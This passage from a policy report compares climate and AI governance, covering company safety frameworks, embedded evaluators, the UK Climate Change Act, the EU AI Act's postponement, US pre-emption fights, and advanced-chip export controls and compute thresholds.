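| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of greenhouse gases, converted to carbon dioxide | None in common, since each company defines its own thresholds |
| Inventory | National emissions reports that use common methods | Safety reports in each company's own format |
| Reviewer | Technical experts, followed by other governments | Evaluators chosen by the company, and outsiders who rely on public information |
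| Timetable | A new pledge and a global stocktake every five years | None in common, although Anthropic reports on risk every three to six months |
| Rule against weakening | Each pledge should go beyond the last, but there is no penalty and countries can leave | None in common, and companies can rewrite their policies |

The lack of a common unit for AI risk is the hardest of these gaps to fill. Governments express their climate pledges in different ways, but UNEP can still add them up and estimate how much warming they would allow. There is no comparable way to combine the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and calculate how much risk would remain if all of them complied. It can even be hard to tell whether a company's new policy is weaker than its old one. For example, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and added regular risk reports, and no common scale exists for comparing the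 two.

A five-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI, as would the IPCC's. The companies can report every few months, without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree on a procedure.

Companies also have more control than governments over whether they keep their promises. A developer can by itself keep a promise to test a model before releasing it, whereas a government that pledges to cut emissions depends on millions of households and firms, and on later governments. A company's broken promise is therefore harder to excuse, provided that outsiders find out about it.

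A California law known as SB 53 has begun to fill one of the gaps. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it harder for a company to break its commitments quietly, but the company can still weaken or withdraw them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

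### Evaluators inside the companies

The existing scores depend on what companies choose to publish. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in would address this weakness. An evaluator with access to internal systems could see unreleased models, failed tests and records of what agents had done, so the public might learn of a broken promise before it caused an accident.

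Embedded evaluators could also help companies trust one another. A developer that wants to slow down only if its rivals do needs to know what they are training, but those rivals won't share their trade secrets. If the same organisation had staff inside each company, it could confirm that all were keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how their models worked.

METR's stay at Anthropic gave it evidence that no outsider could have found in published figures, but the company decided how much of it other researchers could see. Access also depends on the company, and an evaluator who needs permission to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the operator can't refuse them entry or choose someone else. The regulator moves inspectors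 to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

Even an independent evaluator would need a standard to apply. A nuclear inspector can check a plant against the conditions of its licence, but an evaluator at an AI company would mostly have the company's own policy, which the company can change. The evaluator could still report that the company had broken its policy or that the policy was inadequate, which might embarrass the company or alarm its customers. But the Paris Agreement has had expert reviewers and public reports for years, and most governments still filed their pledges late.

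Embedded evaluators would probably do more for AI than expert review has done for climate, because much of the relevant information about AI is secret and few companies need monitoring. But evaluators can work only where a company lets them in, and the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover Chinese developers or any other company that refuses them access.

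## Laws that bind future governments

A law is harder to drop than a safety policy that a company can rewrite itself, because changing a law usually takes a public vote in the legislature. But any legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed, and it may see good reasons to do so just before an expensive rule takes effect.

### Why a good rule may not survive until it applies

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. One example, from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, is a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from building there announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. People build anyway, because they expect the government to give in. Once the houses are standing, dams cost less than the flood damage would, so the government builds them. Sprinz and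 Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, regard time inconsistency as a persistent weakness of climate policy.

Suppose a government announces a rule that will take effect in three years and avoid harm worth 20. Compliance will cost 10 if firms prepare and 25 if they don't. Enforcing the rule therefore brings a net gain of 10 if firms have prepared and a net loss of 5 if they haven't, in which case the government does better by relaxing it. So if firms expect the government to relax the rule, they don't prepare, and the government then relaxes it.

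A firm that must spend the 10 in advance should prepare only if it puts the chance of enforcement above 40 per cent, since 40 per cent of 25 is 10. An industry may also stay unprepared on purpose, because that gives it a strong argument for delay.

The government can solve this by ensuring it would face a political penalty for backing down, which here must be greater than 5. It would then enforce the rule even against unprepared firms, so firms would prepare and the government would never face the penalty. The danger is that if the harm the rule avoids turns out to be worth only 2, the government is stuck with a bad rule.

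### The UK Climate Change Act

Climate framework laws try to create such a cost. The best-known is the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which contains:

- a legal target for 2050, originally an 80 per cent cut in emissions from their 1990 level and, since 2019, net zero
- five-year carbon budgets, which the government must set about 12 years ahead
- an independent Climate Change Committee, which recommends the budgets and reports to Parliament every year
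- a duty on ministers to publish plans for meeting the budgets and to answer the committee's reports

The UK's carbon budgets stop ministers from leaving all the emissions cuts to the government in office just before the 2050 net-zero deadline. There is no fine for missing a budget, but courts can enforce the government's duty to plan how to meet it. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones.

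British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, and the country met its first three carbon budgets. The Act's contribution is hard to measure because emissions had been falling since well before 2008, and the financial crisis and the pandemic made the budgets easier to meet.

Comparisons between countries help only a little. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and found that each new climate law reduced emissions per unit of GDP by about 0.8 per cent a year in its first three years and by 1.8 per cent a year after that. But they counted every kind of climate law, from framework acts to narrow energy rules, and the countries that pass many of them may be more willing to cut emissions anyway.

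Sprinz and Tørstad reviewed 72 articles on long-term climate policy from 21 journals. Some of the research they cite suggests that long-term policies reduce backsliding and reassure investors. But most evaluations cover only 5 to 15 years, and Sprinz and Tørstad conclude there is no systematic evidence on whether framework laws and net-zero targets can survive several changes of government.

The UK may soon provide evidence of whether climate laws can bind future governments. Both main parties supported the Climate Change Act for most of its life, and a Conservative government introduced the net-zero target. In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) criticises this decision in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion to repeal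 the Act from the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie on 2 September, although such motions rarely lead to legislation. Reform UK also promises to scrap net-zero policies. At COP31 in November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham reaffirmed the 2050 target but admitted that the old consensus had "broken down", according to LondonLovesBusiness' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’*.

The Act was still in force in late 2026, but its survival probably depends on the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. A government can also keep the target but weaken the policies meant to meet it. Chartist's *Greenwatch*, an opinion column, describes the Burnham government as retreating from its goal of making 80 per cent of new cars electric by 2030. *UK Scraps EV Mandates and Gas Boiler Rules*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, puts the new figure at 50 per cent. The Act doesn't prevent such a retreat,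 but the Climate Change Committee can calculate how much the retreat would add to emissions and tell Parliament.

### The EU AI Act's postponement

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties set to start on different dates. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay them as part of an "omnibus" law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The table uses dates from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

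| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
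| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay: the technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Unlike in the example, many firms couldn't have prepared fully even if they had wanted to. But the result was the same. By the summer of 2026, enforcing the rules on time would have cost much more than the original plan assumed, and postponing them had become easier.

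The delay will make the next deadline less credible. A company that spent money on complying by August 2026 gained little, while its unprepared competitors got another 16 months. The Commission's draft would have tied the start date to the standards being ready, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains. This would have given companies that dislike the rules a reason to slow down the standards, which their own engineers help to write. The final law has fixed dates instead, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Fixed dates are probably the better design, although the original dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

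Lawmakers also softened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to "ensure" that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

A delay can also encourage companies to rush. In climate policy, economists worry about a "Green Paradox", in which fossil-fuel producers extract more now because they expect stricter rules later. Sprinz and Tørstad report that high extraction costs and limited capacity often weaken this effect. Software companies have fewer such limits. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the December 2027 deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before then.

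The omnibus did not change the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for advanced AI risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new for anyone to judge how firmly the office will use them.

These rules may have survived because developers had prepared for them. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, had signed a code of practice in 2025 that explained how to comply. Once they had paid for compliance, a delay would have saved them little and might have helped rivals that hadn't. A simpler explanation is that the missing standards concerned high-risk systems, so there was less excuse to delay other rules.

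### State laws and federal pre-emption

States have passed the main AI safety laws in the United States. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The governor weakened it before it applied, negotiating the maximum fine for repeat violations down from the $30 million the legislature had approved to $3 million.

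A 2025 Illinois law prohibits AI from providing therapy, and since January 2026 employers in the state have been liable if their use of AI discriminates against workers or applicants. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software in 2026. Illinois could act sooner on hiring partly because it extended an existing civil rights law, which doesn't depend on new technical standards.

Colorado's experience was closer to the EU's. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, then postponed it. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

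State laws face a threat that national climate laws don't, because Congress can override them. This is known as pre-emption. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, the Trump administration tried other methods:

- In December 2025, an executive order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.
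- In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.
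- In November, the Justice Department announced a wider "Super Intelligence" task force that takes over the earlier one's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

None of these is an act of Congress, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law on their own. But the threat of a federal override can still weaken a state law. In the opening example, a firm that sees a 70 per cent chance of an override has no reason to prepare for a state rule, because the chance of enforcement is only 30 per cent.

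A temporary freeze on state AI regulation, which Congress has considered, would also bind future governments, by preventing them from acting. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On METR's long-run trend, the task horizon of the best models would grow about 35-fold in that time.

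The original version of the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so a federal minimum now looks more likely than a freeze on new state duties, although the president could veto either.

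Technology companies want a single national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry estimate that pre-empting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The estimate depends on the trade group's assumptions, and most of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The complaint about conflicting rules is more convincing, particularly for small firms, but a federal minimum wouldn't resolve it because states could still add different duties.

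### A target that lasts and a rule that doesn't

The most important difference between climate law and AI law is that climate law controls a stable quantity. A tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet in 2050 much as it does today. The British Parliament could therefore set an emissions target for 2050 in 2008, without knowing which cars or power stations people would be using by then. It has changed the target once, to make it stricter.

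Nobody could have written a comparable AI target in 2008, and nobody could write one now. Training compute is only a rough substitute. If a legislature fixed today's definitions until 2050, the law would soon cover the wrong systems. AI law therefore has to change often, and each change gives its opponents another chance to weaken it.

Suppose opponents have a 10 per cent chance of weakening a law each time lawmakers revise it. If lawmakers revise it every five years, the law has an 81 per cent chance of lasting a decade without being weakened. If they revise it every year, the chance is 35 per cent. This calculation leaves out revisions that strengthen the law, but as Hale points out, opponents may need only one victory.

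As with company policies, it can be hard to tell when a government has weakened an AI law. If the UK changed its target from net zero back to an 80 per cent cut, the target would clearly be less ambitious. The European omnibus is harder to judge because it delayed some duties, softened another and added new bans. According to its official text, none of this reduces the level of protection. Reasonable people can disagree about that, and voters are unlikely to punish a retreat if experts can't agree that one has happened.

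The EU took 39 months to make the AI Act and about eight to postpone part of it. A short amendment is usually quicker to pass than a new law, and the EU also produced the ban on sexual images in the same eight months. Speed can therefore also help to tighten the rules, at least when the harm is obvious and has identifiable victims.

### Keeping a law both durable and up to date

A legislature can put the purpose of a law in statute and let a regulator change the details, as the EU does with the AI Act's compute threshold. But a regulator can also use this power to weaken the law. The omnibus lets the Commission limit some high-risk duties where other product laws offer equal protection, and companies will almost certainly argue that the laws covering their products do.

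A legislature could allow the regulator to tighten the rules but not loosen them. This would suit carbon better than AI. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold covers more ordinary models, and a regulator that couldn't raise it would waste time on harmless ones. The legislature might only need to make the regulator publish evidence that the models it exempts are safe, so that loosening a rule takes more work than keeping it.

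Scheduled reviews let companies plan for change. *No easy way out* (Scheer, Venghaus and colleagues, 2025) compares how countries changed the guaranteed prices they paid for solar power. Spain set its price so high that by 2008 it had ten times as much solar capacity as planned. It then cut the price drastically, and investment fell almost to zero. Germany cut its price on a yearly schedule. When solar panel costs fell faster than expected, it made several extra cuts and then switched to quarterly cuts, which kept payments fairly close to actual costs.

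Reviews of AI law are also becoming regular. SB 53 requires a California agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027, and the European Commission must regularly review the list of banned practices. German officials could compare the price they set for solar power with the cost of a solar panel, but an AI regulator has no equivalent figure, so its reviews will be less predictable and more open to lobbying.

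Governments can also hand decisions to an independent body, as many do with interest rates. Sprinz and Tørstad note that governments have delegated much less in climate policy, and that even the EU has never created an autonomous climate regulator. The UK's Climate Change Committee can only advise. An independent AI regulator would face a further difficulty because its goal is vague. It is harder to check whether a regulator has kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably low than whether a central bank has met a 2 per cent inflation target. Such a regulator would need more discretion than a central bank and would be harder to hold to account.

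Liability for damage adapts without new legislation. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent can ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Liability also has no start date to postpone, and the original FRONTIER Act would have preserved generally applicable state laws even as it barred new duties on developers. But liability is little help against a decisive catastrophe, and Ojanen argues that path dependence in technology calls for acting in advance instead.

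According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI on 12 November 2026 to stop the development of more advanced systems before they cause harm, citing the spread of bioweapons and cyberattacks. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. Judges are usually reluctant to ban an activity because of harm that hasn't happened yet, so the case will probably be difficult to win.

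Some laws last because enough people would lose from their repeal. In 2023, the Dutch parliament kept a generous subsidy for solar panels because many households had already bought them, even though panels had become much cheaper. In Spain, a deal that compensated coal workers won votes in mining areas. But in Milan, drivers affected by a ban on polluting cars got no compensation, and they moved towards the populist party Lega.

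AI safety law has few supporters of this kind so far. Auditors and security firms would earn money from it, and developers that have already paid to comply may want their rivals to do the same. Those interests could grow quickly once the rules apply, but companies have little to protect while governments keep postponing the rules.

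## Control over advanced chips

A government can't enforce an AI safety law if it doesn't know who is building the systems the law covers. Code and data are easy to copy and hide. But training one of the most capable models also takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI:

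- It is detectable. The chips for a large training run fill a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, and only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain.

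Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. Algorithms, for example, can be hard to control, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses a lot of compute, biases their ratings in favour of compute, but today's leading models all use deep learning.

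### From lithography machines to data centres

Only one company makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The later steps are somewhat less concentrated. The table's figures for 2020 and 2023 come from Sastry and colleagues, and those for 2025 come from Epoch AI and the market researchers TrendForce and Synergy.

| Step | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
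| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of contract production of advanced chips in 2020, and about 70% of all contract chipmaking in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% of graphics chips for data centres in 2023, and about 60% of all AI computing power in 2025 |
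| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | Over 60% of the cloud computing market in 2025 |

Nvidia's second figure is lower mainly because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC makes those chips too, so a government that controlled what TSMC may sell would still reach most of the market.

A country would need many years to replace these companies. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that hadn't yet produced a working chip.

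Fossil fuels have no comparable bottleneck. Dozens of countries extract them, and anyone with a stove or a car can burn them. The Carbon Majors database does trace 80 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to 57 producers. But if one producer cuts its output, others can usually raise theirs, and many of the largest producers belong to governments that depend on the revenue. Climate policy therefore has to change the behaviour of millions of users, while chip policy can start with a handful of suppliers, as ozone policy did with the makers of CFCs.

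Chips also last longer than fuel, so a country that can't buy more can keep using the ones it has for years, whereas a power station soon stops emitting without new coal.

### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. In practice the chips spend time waiting for data, so the developer gets about 40 per cent of that speed. Training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

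100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This developer would cross the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days. After 29 days it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, above which California's SB 53 applies. If it took 90 days instead, it would need only about 3,200 chips to reach the first threshold and about 32,000 to reach the second.

With cooling and networks, 100,000 such chips draw around 150 megawatts, so the site would be hard to miss. An outsider who counted the chips could work out the largest model the developer could train in a given time, but not whether the developer had spent the 90 days training such a model or answering customers' questions.

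### What the control point permits

| Use | What it involves | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers tell a regulator about large training runs | In force in the EU |
| Licensing | Developers need permission for a large training run | No EU or US law requires it |
| Export limits | Governments decide which countries and firms can buy or rent advanced chips | In force in the US since 2022, with many changes |
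| Location checks | Chips or their owners report where the chips are | Nvidia has software for it, but no US law requires it yet |
| Workload checks | Inspectors confirm that a data centre is keeping to an agreed limit | Mostly research |

Reporting requirements are the easiest of these to introduce and to abolish. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

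The newest export limit covers renting advanced chips as well as buying them. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese firms more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers firms from Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. This is far below what frontier training requires, since 750 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶.

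The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has, if the centre later starts serving these firms. Exporters must keep records of how the centre checks its customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Governments could use similar records to find out who is training large models, although this rule wasn't designed for that.

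The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had previously advised that they didn't cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation.

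Location checks are close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips haven't gone to a forbidden destination. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

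Foster's account became more believable at the end of November, when Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have now agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

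*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, criticises the version of the Act that a House committee approved in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and called for "periodic" inspections, which Rehman thinks should be random or at very short notice. Both criticisms seem right. During a one-year delay, the task horizon of the best models would more than triple on METR's long-run trend.

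### Verifying an agreement

An agreement between rival states would need more than location checks. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that strong verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme.

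Inspections have also failed. An Iranian opposition group, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, revealed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year.

An earlier treaty, START I, let the United States and Russia keep inspectors at some of each other's weapons sites around the clock. Inspectors could watch a large data centre in the same way, but their job would be harder because chips, unlike missiles, have more than one purpose. The same chips can run a chatbot one week and train a dangerous model the next. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing without learning the developer's secrets. The United States once rejected a verification method for biological weapons because it might have exposed American companies' proprietary information.

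Sastry and colleagues discuss several technical solutions, such as monitoring that hides the details of a computation, or chips that perform a large training run only if several parties approve. They warned in 2024 that some compute policies still needed fundamental research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed monitoring known chips as an open question. Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide, so they have good reason to hope that such monitoring works.

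### How the control point weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a capability that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after

log 10 / log g years

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this takes 1.3 years. In a 2024 study of language models, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years.

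In the worked estimate, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce the number of chips needed from 100,000 to 10,000 after 2.1 years and to 1,000 after 4.2. A thousand chips need only about 1.5 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do, so the training run would no longer stand out, and a fixed legal threshold would miss it too. Carbon is easier to regulate in this respect because a tonne of coal releases the same amount of carbon dioxide even when a better power station gets more electricity from it.

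Efficiency gains may weaken chip controls more slowly than this, for two reasons. First, small developers may not get the full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most at very large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. Second, the largest developers use the better methods too, so a developer with few chips may stay just as far behind.

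Chip controls are therefore better at keeping one country behind another than at keeping a particular capability out of everyone's reach. That may satisfy a government whose main fear is losing its lead, but having better models offers little protection against someone who uses AI to design a pathogen. The controls mainly delay that danger, which is useful if governments use the time to build defences such as faster vaccine production. They may not even delay it, since Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute.

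Training thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a model. Many recent models can solve harder problems when given longer to work on them, so training compute is now a weaker indicator of what a model can do. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but not use by customers. Export limits work better here, because running a model for millions of people takes even more chips than training it. However, they can do little about a single user, who needs only a few chips.

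Chinese manufacturers could eventually remove the bottleneck, though they were still far behind at the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours strict controls, assumed much higher production in a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He still estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have about 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. That projection depends on China continuing to lack EUV machines and enough advanced memory.

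Open-weight models also weaken the controls, because people can download them instead of training their own. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. That lag may have changed. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, Xiaomi's best model was 12 points behind Anthropic's. Another Epoch estimate from 2025 found that a single gaming card could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If these lags last, limiting who can train models with a given capability would delay free access to it by less than a year, unless the limit also covers the developers of open models.

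Some of those developers may already have got past the export limits. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found signs that leading Chinese open-weight models had been trained on banned Nvidia chips. The evidence is indirect, but US officials had made similar claims. The controls still seem to hurt, since Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

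### Is chip policy short-termist?

American export policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS reinforces the restrictions | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS adds more equipment and high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
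| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The administration allows the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries | Tighter |

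Some of these changes are reasonable, since the world's best chip in 2023 matters less three years later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, despite the "fits and starts". Climate policy has had similar reversals but has not always moved in one direction overall.

But allowing the H200 sales looks like a typical short-termist choice, because the revenue came immediately and any harm would come later. The government would also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the licence records on 19 November. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the administration approved 879,000 chips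 for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. That is almost nine times the number in the worked estimate.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, before announcing on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

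The sales also had a long-term justification. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If he is right, strict controls are the short-termist choice, because they preserve an American lead now but help create a self-sufficient Chinese industry later. But Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. China was apparently going to build up its own industry whether or not it could buy American chips, although tighter controls might still speed this up.

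The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports two very different estimates of the revenue at stake. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said it would have no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, restricting chip sales costs much less than leaving coal in the ground, at least while demand exceeds supply.

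Even so, Nvidia has fought hard against the restrictions. In 2025, it led a successful effort to strip that year's defence bill of the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the act, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against it. That would be about 0.2 per cent of what Nvidia later earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter.

Chip policy might look different if it were meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The controls don't slow American developers. A larger American lead could give those developers time to be careful, and Anthropic's policy allows for delay if the company is clearly ahead. But the lead wouldn't improve safety if developers used it to move faster.

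Restricting China's access to chips may also make the bottleneck less useful for an agreement with China. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls encourage other countries to build separate supply chains, and an inspection system based on American chips couldn't cover those. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar problem in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of nuclear materials under the Baruch Plan. According to one study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could suspect the same of hardware checks on chips that the United States can withhold.

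Congress may now make the policy harder to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Trump has also opposed selling Blackwells to China for now. But according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in November that sales might be acceptable in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced. Waiting until then makes sense if the only aim is to stay ahead, but if training efficiency triples every year in the meantime, each chip will do as much training as 9 to 27 do today.

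## Clubs that penalise outsiders

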